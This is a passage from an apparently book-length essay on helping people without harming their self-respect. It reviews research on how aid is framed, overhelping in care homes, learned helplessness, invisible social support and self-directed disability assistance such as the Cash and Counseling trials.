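A provider can also change how it describes a payment. Stanford News (2020) mentions two American programmes for people on low incomes, the Earned Income Tax Credit and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. The first name implies that recipients have achieved something, while the second describes them as needy. Sociologists have found that people who get the tax credit are more likely to put the money towards education and their future. But the programmes differ in much more than their names, since only people with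 earnings get the credit.

Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, gave 565 residents of two poor settlements in Nairobi the same one-time payment to spend as they liked, and varied only how it was described. A randomly chosen third heard that its purpose was to relieve poverty, which is how large African cash programmes usually describe their payments. Another third heard that it was meant to empower individuals, and the rest that it was meant to empower the community. Recipients then answered questions and chose between videos that taught business skills and videos for entertainment.

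Both empowerment messages raised people's self-efficacy (their confidence that they could achieve their goals) and their hopes of moving up in life. Only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos. IDinsight's *Dignity Report 2023* cites the experiment as evidence that dignity messaging reduces the stigma of aid, but the results support this for only one of the two messages. The team committed in advance to an analysis plan, set out in Abraham's *More Than Money* (2020), so it had less room to pick out flattering results.

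The experiment has several limits. Every recipient heard one of the three messages, so it cannot show whether talk of empowerment raised people's confidence or talk of poverty lowered it. The researchers measured the effects straight after the message, and choosing a video is a small commitment. Self-efficacy also differs from self-respect, since a person can be confident of succeeding in business and still think officials are entitled to order her about.

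I also worry about telling people what unconditional money is for. A mother who hears that a payment is meant to strengthen her community may wonder whether she is allowed to spend it on shoes. Some people at Kiryandongo worried at first about what the $1,000 would oblige them to do, and GiveDirectly's staff had to talk it through with them.

The second study may be the most useful. Thomas and colleagues asked recipients to predict which message would work best in their own community, and these predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small trial runs or people's ratings of how much they liked each message. A third study found that the message that suited recipients best did not make donors less willing to give. This is some evidence against the argument, common among aid agencies, that pitiful descriptions of the poor are justified because donors respond to them.

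### The shame of asking

Some people feel ashamed of being poor before they have any contact with an aid provider. In *Poverty in Global Perspective*, Robert Walker and colleagues (2013) interviewed adults and children living in poverty in Britain, China, India, Norway, Pakistan, South Korea and Uganda. Poor families in Norway own far more than poor families in rural Uganda, but their accounts were very similar. People pretended to be coping, avoided friends, despised themselves, or insisted that other poor people were the undeserving ones. The researchers were looking for shame, because they had set out to examine the economist Amartya Sen's claim that it is part of poverty everywhere, but finding it in seven such different countries still supports the claim.

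Shelley Taylor, David Sherman, Heejung Kim and colleagues (2004), in *Culture and Social Support*, found that Asians and Asian Americans were less likely than European Americans to turn to others when under stress. They seemed to hold back because they worried about burdening people, losing face or disturbing the group.

In a later experiment, Taylor, Kim, Sherman and a colleague had participants prepare for a stressful task either by writing to someone close to ask for support or by thinking about a group they valued. Asking for support was more stressful for Asians and Asian Americans, while thinking about the group was more stressful for European Americans. The participants were students in the United States writing to friends or relatives, so the results may not apply to a refugee asking an official for help. Still, they suggest that providers should not assume help naturally begins with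 a request.

Arie Nadler (1986) compared Israelis from cities with Israelis from kibbutzim, communal settlements whose members shared work and property. He gave them a task on which they could ask for help, and told them he would compare either their own scores or their group's scores with those of others. Kibbutz members asked for more help when the group's result was at stake, and city dwellers when their own was. Each group found asking easier when the help served something their upbringing had taught them to value, so neither was simply more ashamed of asking.

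Two findings look general to me. People in very different places dislike receiving aid in public or from rude staff, and people who cannot support themselves tend to feel ashamed of it. The first finding rests on interviews in seven countries and the second on Walker's research, also in seven countries, though "respect" may cover different expectations in each. Other findings vary by place, including which goods cause offence, whether people want cash, how they like a payment to be described, how hard it is to ask, and how they feel about repaying a gift. Attitudes can also differ within a country. In Colombia, men tended to see food aid as a sign that they could not provide, while women saw it as food.

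A provider that waits for requests will therefore miss some people in need, such as the proud families in the Philippines. It could ask a respected person to suggest names, but Afghans accused community leaders of corruption when those leaders chose the recipients. Visiting every household is slower but avoids both problems.

### Checking the delivery

The table lists what a provider should check before delivering aid and, for each check, the kind of complaint that means the provider got it wrong. Most of the complaints come from the interviews.

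| Question for the provider | Complaint that shows failure |
|---|---|
| Can people receive the aid at home, or at least out of sight of others? | Women had to take sanitary supplies in front of men |
| Does everyone know who gets what, and why? | Neighbours quarrel, or say that the names came out at random |
| Have recipients looked at the goods beforehand? | Muslim families got tinned pork, or white cloth that looked like a burial shroud |
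| Can people speak to someone who is able to change a decision? | A text message told a family that its aid had stopped, and nobody had visited |
| Do staff speak to recipients as adults? | Staff shouted, or talked as if people could not decide their own future |
| If the aid is cash, is it safe, regular and easy to spend? | The money went on bribes, or collecting it took all day |
| Can people get help without having to ask for it? | Families who plainly need help never come |
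| Do recipients have a say in running things? | Displaced people say that aid workers live well off their misery |

A provider also has to make sure that complaints reach it. Complaint boxes and telephone hotlines did not work for the Rohingya, because fewer than 30 per cent could read and they could not legally buy SIM cards. They preferred talking face to face or into a voice recorder. In Somalia, by contrast, people made good use of a free telephone number. Many Syrians had learned to put up with humiliation for fear that protest would bring more of it. A provider that receives no complaints should therefore send someone other than the person who hands out the aid to ask.

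Some complaints will concern problems that no aid agency can fix, such as a ban on working. Mosel and Holloway advise agencies to admit this instead of promising dignity. A 30-year-old Rohingya woman said she felt dignified when aid workers spoke to her calmly, listened to what she needed, and were honest about whether they could help.

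## How much to do for someone: overhelping and learned helplessness

Care home staff must decide every day how much of the washing and dressing to leave to each resident. Residents may lose abilities they still have if staff do too much, and may go cold, dirty or hungry if staff do too little. Researchers have paid more attention to overhelping, starting with the German psychologist Margret Baltes, whose teams observed residents and staff in nursing homes.

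### What staff respond to

Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, studied 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. Observers recorded acts in sequence so that the researchers could see what usually followed each one. A resident acted independently if she washed her own face and dependently if she waited for a carer to do it. A carer supported dependence by taking the flannel from her and independence by encouraging her to carry on.

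The observers recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents mostly acted independently, but the most common staff behavior was supporting dependence. Even after a resident acted independently, staff were more likely to support dependence than independence.

In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980) observed six staff and their 48 patients on another ward for an hour each morning over 11 days. The observers' records agreed closely (average reliability 0.946 out of 1). Staff almost always supported dependent acts but usually did not respond when patients did something for themselves.

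*On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents* (1983) reports observations of 40 residents, made over 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart. Again, residents consistently received support when they were dependent in self-care, but got no consistent response when they cared for themselves. Baltes called these patterns the dependency-support script and the independence-ignore script. She explained their effects by reinforcement, the tendency to repeat what gets rewarded. A resident who has few visitors finds a carer's company rewarding, and she gets more of it by not washing herself.

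This doesn't show that the script gradually reduces residents' independence. Residents in both 1980 studies acted independently more often than dependently, although staff gave them little encouragement. Barton and colleagues inferred that something other than staff, perhaps the satisfaction of managing alone, sustained this independence. In the 1983 study, residents' behaviour was stable over six months, and those who had lived in the home longest behaved much like the others. But the long-stayers may have been unusually hardy. *Natural course of care dependency in residents of long-term care facilities* reports that highly dependent residents are more likely to die.

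The observations also cannot show whether a particular act of help was unnecessary. A man who cannot lift his arms will act dependently, and his carer is right to wash him. But the pattern was similar for residents in better and worse health, which suggests that staff were following a routine rather than responding to what each person could do. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* goes further, arguing that staff can create a need for care by treating people as if they already have it.

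Drawing on a series of studies, Baltes and Wahl (1996) reported in *Patterns of Communication in Old-Age* that relatives in private homes followed the script too. It was specific to old age, so helpers may be responding partly to what they expect of old people. Some of the 14 care-home staff interviewed for *Care for older adults with disabilities in Long Term Care Facility* confused physical dependence with mental decline, and one described helping wheelchair users as a habit. Time probably matters as well, since a carer can button a cardigan much faster than a man with stiff fingers can.

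Trials that changed staff behaviour are better evidence that it affects residents. Baltes and Wahl reported that attempts to change the scripts succeeded and that older people did significantly more for themselves as a result. In one trial, published in 1994, Baltes, Eva-Maria Neumann and Susan Zank trained nursing-home staff to notice and encourage independent behaviour. The trained staff encouraged it more, and their residents did more for themselves, though this does not necessarily mean that the residents gained self-respect.

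Providers can also work directly with residents. In *Effects of a multimodal activation program (SimA-P) in residents of nursing homes*, 25.3 per cent of the 83 residents who took part in an activation programme became more independent in daily activities, against 6.9 per cent of the 131 who did not. Psychological wellbeing improved in 41.0 per cent of participants and 12.9 per cent of non-participants. Independence declined in 30.1 per cent of participants and 45.8 per cent of non-participants. Much of the programme's value was in slowing decline, so a provider that looked only at whether residents improved would underestimate it.

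### What learned helplessness is

People often attribute the passivity of care-home residents to learned helplessness, which is passivity that develops after someone experiences events they cannot control. The idea comes from experiments on dogs. In 1967 the American psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group got shocks of the same length but could not stop them, and a third group got none. A day later, the researchers gave all the dogs shocks that they could escape by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs in the second group failed to escape on almost every trial, while the dogs in the first group learned to jump. Both groups had received the same amount of shock the day before, so the difference came from whether they could control it.

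Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. Donald Hiroto found something similar in students in 1974, using loud noise instead of shocks. Students who had been unable to stop the noise were later worse at learning to stop it when they could.

In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale proposed that helplessness also depends on how people explain their failures. It lasts longer and spreads to more activities when they blame something permanent and general. A resident who blames a sprained wrist when she cannot open a jar expects to open jars again. If she blames old age, she may also stop trying to do her hair.

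In 2016, after decades of research on rats' brains, Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the theory backwards, and argued that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged bad events. Such events activate cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem that releases serotonin, and this activity inhibits escape. When an animal can control the event, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the activity. The animal learns that it has control, and this learning also protects it against later shocks that it cannot stop.

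The original theory held that passivity is learned, so if a resident was passive, the carers who did everything for her were an obvious possible cause. On the revised theory, she may be passive because she has been through a long illness, a bereavement and a move she did not want, and nothing since has shown her that she can affect what happens to her. Withdrawing help would not fix that, and might be one more bad event beyond her control. She needs to see her own actions have an effect, which she can do while still receiving a great deal of help.

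The experiments gave dogs shocks, so they didn't test help. Baltes's residents also differed from the dogs because acting dependently reliably brought someone to them. Baltes therefore called this learned dependency, not learned helplessness. The residents had some control over other people, although they got it by giving up tasks they could have done. A resident is closer to the dogs' position if staff wash, feed and move her on their own timetable whatever she says, which can happen whether they do too much for her or too little.

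### Giving residents more control

In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of an American nursing home. On one floor, the manager told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, offered them a plant to look after, and let them choose which night to see a film. On the other, he told residents that the staff were responsible for making them happy. Nurses watered their plants, and the home chose their film night. Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93 per cent of the residents with more responsibility had improved overall, against 21 per cent of the others.

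Eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of the 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other. This is the experiment's most famous result but one of its least secure. In a 1978 correction, Rodin and Langer acknowledged a calculation error and said the difference was only marginally significant. A standard test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 91 suggests, because Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments rather than individual residents. A more cheerful head nurse on one floor could have produced the same pattern. The study left out residents who were bedridden or unable to communicate, who are the most dependent on staff. And because several things were changed at once, we cannot tell whether the talk, the plant or the choice of film night made the difference.

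Richard Schulz used a cleaner design in the same year, though with only 40 people. He randomly assigned residents of a retirement home to four equal groups, three of which were visited by students. One group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, another knew the times in advance, and the third had visits without warning. The fourth group had no visits. Residents who chose their visits did better on several measures of health and mood than those who had surprise visits or none, but no better than those who knew the times in advance. A home that cannot let residents decide everything may still help them by keeping to its timetable.

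Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed these residents up between two and three and a half years later. Those who had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended, while the others stayed about the same. The groups were tiny, but the result is a serious warning to anyone planning a short pilot scheme. Langer and Rodin's residents did not decline in this way, possibly because they had been encouraged to see responsibility as their own and could go on exercising it after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had controlled only the visits, which stopped. A pilot scheme should leave people with something they can keep using, such as a skill or a say in their own timetable, unless the provider can afford to continue it.

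### Bodily dependence and dignity

Choosing when to watch a film does little for someone who cannot get to the toilet alone. In *Exploring perceptions of dignity among older adults living in nursing homes*, Sunzi, Luo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 residents of five homes in Sichuan, China, and reported that physical decline threatened residents' self-image, privacy and freedom to choose. Staff eased the embarrassment of intimate care by knocking before entering, protecting privacy and offering reassurance.

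This study is weak evidence by itself because several of its quotations don't fit its sample. It attributes one to a member of a samurai family and another to a resident aged ten. But its main conclusions agree with the interviews that Porcel-Gálvez and colleagues reviewed.

Some people feel independent even though they need a lot of care. *Older adults’ experiences of self-determination when needing homecare services* found this among people receiving care at home, and described a shift from seeing self-determination as doing things alone to seeing it as sharing decisions. Researchers shadowed 17 residents for a day each for *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*. Such residents can generally make their own decisions but often depend on others to carry them out.

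The difference between deciding and doing matters for self-respect. One woman may be unable to dress herself but tell the carer which dress she wants, while another can dress herself but must wear what the staff put out. The second is more independent on most scales of daily living, but the home gives her choices less weight. Some disabled people protect their right to decide by employing their own helpers.

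Accepting help may also be a sensible way to save energy. Baltes (1996), in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age*, argued that dependency can be a resourceful way to adapt to the losses of ageing. A man who is too tired to talk after an hour of dressing may prefer to let somebody dress him so that he can spend the morning with his friends.

### Too little help

Giving too little help can look like respect for independence. An understaffed care home may say that it encourages residents to do things for themselves when its staff have no time to help. *Care Dependency of Hospitalized Stroke Patients* notes that too much assistance may undermine independence and too little leaves needs unmet.

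Recipients sometimes hide their needs. Jukema, Oude Veldhuis and colleagues (2019), in *Care Dependency*, analysed interviews with 32 older people living at home and warned that the common wish not to be a burden may leave needs unmet. Shame can also keep people from seeking help. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* reports that residents who are ashamed of their impairments feel less autonomous and seek less help than those who accept their limits.

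In the same research, residents who experienced more autonomy were also more willing to rely on staff. A provider might worry instead that giving residents more say would lead them to refuse care. Asking for help may be easier when it doesn't mean giving up every other decision.

A passive resident may have had too much help or too little, so carers need to look at what happened before she became passive and what happens when they change something.

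| What the carer notices | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Staff now do a task that she managed last month, and her health has not changed | Too much help |
| She starts a task, but the carer always finishes it | Too much help |
| She finishes the task but is in pain or exhausted | Too little help |
| She drinks less so that she won't need the toilet | Too little help |
| She does nothing even with time and encouragement | Possibly illness, depression or a lost skill, so a nurse should assess her |

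Family caregivers and nurses may also disagree about how much help someone needs, so the stroke researchers recommend comparing their assessments. If a daughter says that her mother can wash alone and the nurse says that she cannot, the daughter may be remembering how her mother was last year, or the nurse may have seen her only when everyone was in a hurry. They could find out by letting the mother try on a quiet morning, with somebody close enough to step in.

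### An example: getting dressed

Suppose an 82-year-old woman moves into a care home six weeks after a stroke that has weakened her right arm. She understands everything and can stand if she holds a rail. After watching her dress, a carer agrees this plan with her.

| Step | What she does | What the carer does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing clothes | Decides what to wear | Opens the wardrobe and asks |
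| Getting ready | Says where she wants to sit | Puts the clothes within reach, in order |
| Blouse | Puts in her good arm and does up the buttons | Guides her weak arm into the sleeve, then leaves her to it |
| Trousers | Pulls them up with her good hand | Puts them over her feet and steadies her as she stands |
| Socks and shoes | Asks for them to be looser or tighter | Puts them on |

This is autonomy-oriented help for the steps she can manage and a full solution for the rest. The rail matters too. *A realist review of the contribution of person-centred cultures* draws on seven documents to argue that accessible surroundings and encouragement from staff help residents preserve their independence and self-worth. A blouse with larger buttons might help her as much as encouragement does.

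The plan may add little staff time, though the usual objection is that it takes too long. Suppose the carer could dress her completely in 8 minutes, whereas the plan takes 25. If the carer has to be in the room for only 10 of those minutes and can help the woman next door during the other 15, the plan adds 2 minutes of staff time, not 17. If the woman who is dressing were likely to fall when left alone, the carer would have to stay, and the plan would add much more.

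The carer should also praise her or chat while she buttons the blouse, not only while putting her shoes on for her. Otherwise she gets company only for the steps she cannot do, which is the pattern Baltes observed.

They should review the plan after two weeks, because her arm may still be recovering, then every three months, and also after a fall, an infection or a hospital stay. In *Natural course of care dependency*, most surviving residents needed about the same amount of care over two consecutive six-month periods, but 25 per cent came to need more and 10 per cent came to need less, so an unreviewed plan would have been wrong for about a third of them.

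At each review, the carer should ask what she wants as well as what she can do. On the day her grandson visits, she may want the carer to do up all the buttons so that she isn't tired when he arrives. The carer should do so, and not write in the notes that she has lost the ability.

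## Help that the recipient does not notice

When a carer lays out a resident's clothes in the order they go on, the resident may not think of it as help. Psychologists use the term "invisible support" for help that the recipient does not notice or does not count as help. If help hurts people mainly by implying that they cannot manage, help they don't notice should not hurt them.

### Comparing two diaries

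People who believe that others would help them in a crisis tend to be healthier and happier than people who don't. But when researchers asked about help people had received, they often found no benefit, and sometimes found that recipients felt worse. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000), in *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*, suspected that the help did some good but that knowing about it caused distress.

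Researchers studied 68 couples in which one partner was about to sit the New York State bar examination, which law graduates must pass to practise. Each day for about a month, the examinee recorded in a diary whether the partner had given support, and the partner recorded in a separate diary whether he or she had given any. Support was invisible if the partner reported giving it but the examinee did not report receiving it. The diaries contained many such cases.

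The researchers then used both diaries to predict the examinee's mood the next day, adjusting for mood on the day of the entries. Examinees who reported receiving emotional support tended to be more anxious and depressed the next day. Among examinees who gave the same answer about receiving support, those whose partners reported giving it tended to be less depressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing support adds 0.2 points to the examinee's depression score the next day and that the partner's giving it subtracts 0.1.

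| What the diaries say | Change in next day's depression score |
|---|---|
| Neither reports support | 0 |
| Only the partner reports it | −0.1 |
| Both report it | +0.1 |
| Only the examinee reports it | +0.2 |

Invisible support does best because the examinee gets the benefit without the cost of noticing.

This definition of invisible support is clever but crude. It covers a partner who quietly cancels a dinner that would have tired the examinee, but also a partner who exaggerates how kind he has been and an examinee who has forgotten a kind word by bedtime.

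A failed practice paper might also bring someone comfort that evening and leave them gloomy the next day, so that the comfort would seem to have caused the gloom. Shrout, Bolger and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, describe how their group tested this with simulated data and concluded that the analysis guarded well against the possibility that distress attracts support. A shared cause, like the failed paper, was a more serious threat, but they thought it unlikely to produce effects as large as those in the diaries.

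The effect of noticing help also depended on the kind of help. Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006), in *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, studied practical support, such as taking over the cooking, in the same couples. Examinees who noticed practical support were not significantly worse off the next day, and when partners reported giving it, examinees were less tired and more energetic. Noticed emotional support was associated with more anger, anxiety and depression. Emotional support that examinees did not notice had no detectable effect on anger or tiredness, so its benefits were narrower than the first study might suggest.

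### Obvious advice before a speech

Niall Bolger and David Amarel (2007) tested the idea in the laboratory, where they could decide who got which kind of help. In three experiments, they told undergraduates to give an impromptu speech that others would evaluate. In two, a student secretly working with the researchers gave some participants practical advice on preparing. In the third, the help was reassurance. Some participants got the help openly, and others got it in a way that did not seem like help. A student can, for example, pick up good advice by overhearing someone else ask for it.

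Open help made participants more distressed than no help or disguised help did. Shrout and colleagues report that the experimenters found considerable evidence that open help did so by making recipients feel less capable, and no evidence that recipients felt worse because they compared themselves with the helper.

This complicates the threat-to-self-esteem model. Fisher and Nadler attributed their 1974 results to recipients comparing themselves with a similar helper, but these students seem to have been hurt by what the help implied about them. If so, choosing helpers whom recipients won't compare themselves with is not enough. The helpers must also avoid suggesting that the recipient is likely to fail. That may be hard when help is given openly, because a stranger who volunteers advice has presumably decided that you need it.

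All the participants were students who did not know their helper, so the experiments provide little evidence about married couples. A wife's advice might annoy her husband because it is clumsy or because he wanted sympathy, or it might please him because it came from her. In a later diary study with more than three times as many couples as the first, some examinees felt closer to their partners after receiving support, some were in a worse mood, and some reported both.

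### Help that fits the person

In *The Paradox of Received Social Support* (2009), Maisel and Gable thought that the quality of help might matter more than whether the recipient noticed it. They asked 67 couples who lived together to fill in a questionnaire every night for two weeks. On days when participants had told their partner about a problem from outside the relationship, they rated the partner's responsiveness, meaning how far the partner had understood them, valued their abilities and opinions, and made them feel cared for. Partners rated how responsive they had tried to be.

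The table gives the change from days when neither partner reported sharing a problem. Participants rated all three outcomes on five-point scales. Changes of 0.14 or more in either direction are statistically significant.

| Support that day | Sadness | Anxiety | Feeling connected to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only recipient reported it, low responsiveness | +0.28 | +0.32 | −0.48 |
| Only recipient reported it, high responsiveness | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
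| Only partner reported it, low responsiveness | +0.14 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| Only partner reported it, high responsiveness | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

Unnoticed help was harmless only when the partner had tried to be responsive. When people noticed responsive help, they were no sadder than on a day without a problem and felt closer to their partner. Unnoticed help did not bring people closer, presumably because they could not feel grateful for it.

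Maisel and Gable split the days at the average responsiveness rating, which was about 4 out of 5, so fairly good support could count as "low". Participants also rated their mood and their partner's responsiveness on the same night, and a miserable person may judge a partner harshly. Maisel and Gable found that the previous day's mood did not predict the next day's ratings, but this does not rule out an effect within the same evening.

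*Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support*, a later paper, combines eight studies of whether support helps recipients manage their own situation. How well support did this predicted outcomes such as motivation better than how responsive it was. Participants who got more of this kind of support were more motivated to do well in a stressful speech, and the more motivated ones spoke better. This suggests that an adviser can be warm and still leave a claimant no better able to deal with the benefits office.

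### When people need to see that someone cares

In *When Visibility Matters*, Girme, Overall and Simpson (2013) filmed 61 couples in New Zealand as they talked for five minutes about something one partner wanted to improve about themselves. Trained observers rated how much open and how much invisible emotional support the other partner gave. Open support included reassurance and obvious affection. Invisible support included talking as equals, straightening the partner's collar, or mentioning how someone else had got through a similar difficulty.

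People who found the conversation distressing felt more supported and thought it more useful when their partner gave more open support. People who were not distressed thought it less useful when they received more open support. Distressed people whose partners gave little open support felt particularly unsupported, so a helper who stays discreet with somebody who is distressed may seem not to care.

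Invisible support made no difference to how people judged the conversation, even though the partners who gave it said they had been supportive. The researchers then telephoned the participants every three months for a year. Each extra point of invisible support was associated with 0.36 points more progress towards the goal, both measured on seven-point scales. This held whether or not the person had been distressed. Open support did not predict progress.

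A five-minute conversation is more likely to have shown how the couple usually talked than to have changed somebody's whole year. The link remained when the researchers adjusted for relationship quality and how often the couple discussed the goal, but people with tactful partners may differ in other ways. Participants also judged their own progress.

These results support a different kind of invisible help from the kind in the bar-exam diaries. The recipients knew that they were discussing their own problem with someone who loved them, but they did not notice that a story about a cousin's driving test was meant to encourage them. Part of the benefit may have come from talking as equals, which a helper can do without hiding anything.

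The theory has had mixed results since. In her doctoral thesis, *Attention and support visibility in the receipt of social support*, Rutherford (2013) found little evidence for her predictions, although some results were consistent with the theory. *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a review of the research, concludes that invisible support can avoid the unintended harm that open support sometimes does. It also describes when people need each kind as a question still worth asking, which seems right because the answer varied so much with distress and with the quality of the help.

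### What hidden help keeps from the recipient

Suppose a woman has been paying her father's landlord £200 a month for three years and has asked the landlord not to mention it. Her father, a retired printer, believes his pension covers the rent and is proud of that. He has a home he could not otherwise afford and feels good about himself. By the measures in these studies, her help has been a complete success.

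The objection to his daughter secretly paying part of his rent is that she has withheld an important fact about his life. Because he thought he could afford the flat, he turned down a cheaper one near his oldest friend and lent his nephew money. He might have decided differently if he had known. He also cannot plan for the payments to stop, and if she loses her job, his rent will go up by £200 without warning.

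Self-esteem that depends on hidden help can collapse when the recipient discovers the help. A man who learns that his family has secretly been helping with his rent loses his pride in paying it. He may also feel foolish for having boasted about it, wonder what else his family has arranged, and start to doubt things he did manage alone.

His self-respect depends on how he responds to the discovery. He might be furious that his daughter made the decision for him. His self-esteem would have fallen, but his anger would show that he still thinks his choices count. Or he might decide that she was right to keep it from an old man who would only have made a fuss. He might then go on feeling loved and quite pleased with himself, with his self-esteem intact, but he would have lost some self-respect by accepting that other people may settle his affairs without asking him.

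The recipient may never find out, and then his view of himself will not change. But by Margalit's test for humiliation, he has good reason to consider his self-respect injured whether or not he knows about the help. Defending the secret on the grounds that he is happy would also mean defending the hostel whose contented residents let staff open their letters.

The studies of invisible support measured mood, closeness and progress, but not how recipients felt when they learned what somebody had done. Researchers could find out by asking couples to compare diaries at the end of a study. Most people would probably be pleased to learn that a partner had done the shopping for a month, but they might react differently to learning that he had telephoned their employer.

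### Why tact is different

The objection that unnoticed help is deceptive can be taken too far. People often do small things for each other without mentioning them. A husband who keeps the children quiet while his wife studies has not deceived her, and it would be tiresome if he told her every evening. Treating every unmentioned kindness as a lie would rule out much ordinary affection.

The difference is partly that the wife could easily find out, since she can ask why the house is quiet and he would tell her. The printer's daughter had to recruit the landlord to keep the truth from her father. The wife would also probably not have decided anything differently had she known, whereas the printer made several decisions that depended on what he could afford.

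A critic might answer that the helper still decides which facts matter, and may decide wrongly. Suppose a manager quietly corrects the figures in a new employee's reports to spare her embarrassment. She needs to know about the mistakes to stop making them, and she may be promoted into a job she cannot do. So, as well as meaning well, a helper should ask himself what the recipient would want to know, and be willing to answer truthfully if she asks.

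People can also agree in advance to help that they won't notice. Someone studying for an exam may ask her partner to handle the bills for a month without mentioning them. She doesn't know what he has paid, but she chose not to know and can change her mind. This keeps most of the advantage of invisible support without taking the decision away from her.

### Choosing between quiet and open help

Practical help that reduces someone's work can usually be given without drawing attention to it, particularly when the person is coping and wants to concentrate. Encouragement can too, and it often works better as a conversation between equals than as reassurance. But when the recipient is upset, the helper should let her see that he cares. If he cannot tell how upset she is, he can ask.

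Helpers may be too reluctant to help openly. Manis (2022), in *People systematically underestimate how positively recipients will respond to social support*, reports research in which recipients welcomed support more than people had expected. Shang and colleagues similarly found that helpers underestimate gratitude. But a recipient can be glad of support and still feel more anxious the next day.

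Recipients should be told about help that affects what they can afford, what they can do, or any other decision they have to make. This includes most of what an institution provides. If a council secretly pays part of a tenant's heating bill, she cannot appeal when the payments stop, because she does not know she was receiving them. The council should tell her about the payments, but it need not tell her neighbours.

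Institutions can still be tactful by changing things for everybody. If a library has a level entrance, a man in a wheelchair can get in without anyone offering him a hand at the steps. He knows that the entrance helps him, but no one has singled him out as needing help.

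## Letting recipients direct their own help

A level entrance lets a man in a wheelchair into the library, but he may still need someone to wash and dress him. People who need that kind of help every day know they are getting it, so a provider cannot protect their self-respect by being discreet. In the early 1970s, disabled people in California proposed that those who need such help should direct it.

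### Independence as control

In 1962 Ed Roberts enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley. Polio had paralysed him from the neck down when he was 14, and he slept in an iron lung, a metal cylinder that enclosed his body. The student residences could not take it, so he lived in the campus hospital. Other severely disabled students joined him there and hired attendants with state money. In 1972 Roberts and others founded the Center for Independent Living, which helped disabled people find attendants and housing so that they could live in their own homes.

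Doctors and rehabilitation workers usually measured independence by how many daily tasks a person could do unaided, and by that measure Roberts could never be independent. The movement argued that people are independent if they decide what help they get, who gives it, and when and how, even if they need help all day. In 1979 the American researcher Gerben DeJong wrote that a person who dresses in 15 minutes with help and then goes to work is more independent than one who takes two hours to dress alone and then has to stay at home.

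Directing their own help might protect recipients' self-respect because it changes what they infer from being helped. If a carer decides how to lift a woman out of bed, she may conclude that her opinion does not matter. If she tells him to move her left leg first, the help shows only that she cannot move the leg herself, which she already knew. *A threat to the understanding of oneself* (Lykkegaard and Delmar, 2013) cites interview studies in which people who used ventilators at home said that the right help gave them a sense of freedom.

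### How self-directed assistance works

In self-directed assistance, the disabled person chooses and instructs their helpers and can dismiss them. Suppose a woman with muscular dystrophy needs help getting up, washing and cooking. An official assesses how many hours of help she needs, and the scheme gives her a budget based on those hours. She plans how to spend it, advertises for an assistant, interviews the applicants and teaches the one she hires to use her hoist. If he keeps arriving late, she can replace him.

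The recipient may also become her assistant's legal employer, responsible for his wages, payroll taxes, insurance and time off. Some schemes let her choose and instruct the assistant while an agency employs him.

| Task | Ordinary agency care | She employs the assistant | An agency employs the assistant she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assistant | Agency | She does | She does |
| Deciding what he does and when | Mostly the agency | She does | She does |
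| Training him | Agency | She does | Both |
| Ending the arrangement | Agency | She dismisses him | She asks the agency for someone else |
| Wages, tax and employment law | Agency | She is responsible | Agency |

Cash and Counseling, an American programme, lets recipients direct their help without doing all the paperwork. Brown, Carlson and colleagues (2007) report in *Cash & Counseling* that people who qualified for help at home under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, could take a monthly allowance instead of agency care. They could use it to hire relatives or friends and buy equipment. A counsellor helped them plan their spending, and a bookkeeping service paid the wages and taxes.

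### The American trials

Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey tested the programme on 6,583 volunteers. The researchers randomly offered half of them the allowance, left the rest with agency care, and interviewed both groups nine months later. The median allowance for adults was $313 a month in Arkansas, $829 in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey.

Each cell below gives the percentage for people offered the allowance, then the percentage for people left with agency care. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

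| Adults | Unmet need for help with daily living | Paid carer was rude or disrespectful | Very satisfied with how they were spending their life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, under 65 | 26 / 41* | 11 / 30* | 43 / 23* |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 36 / 37 | 12 / 16 | 56 / 37* |
| Florida, under 60 | 27 / 34* | 17 / 18 | 64 / 50* |
| Florida, 60 and over | 43 / 47 | 16 / 20 | 36 / 28* |
| New Jersey, under 65 | 46 / 55* | 19 / 30* | 38 / 21* |
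| New Jersey, 65 and over | 44 / 58* | 15 / 20 | 47 / 25* |

People offered the allowance were no worse off on any of 11 measures of health problems, such as falls and bedsores, and did significantly better in about a third of the comparisons. Many of them never received the allowance, so the figures probably understate its effect on those who did.

Control may not account for all of the difference. In Arkansas, where agencies were short of workers, 95 per cent of the younger adults offered the allowance were getting paid help at nine months, against 68 per cent of those not offered it. Some of the gain there must have come from simply having a paid helper. But Brown and colleagues report that the gains remained after they adjusted for how much of their expected benefit people received. Total hours of care, including unpaid help from relatives, were also no higher among people offered the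 allowance, so a better fit between the help and the person is a plausible part of the explanation.

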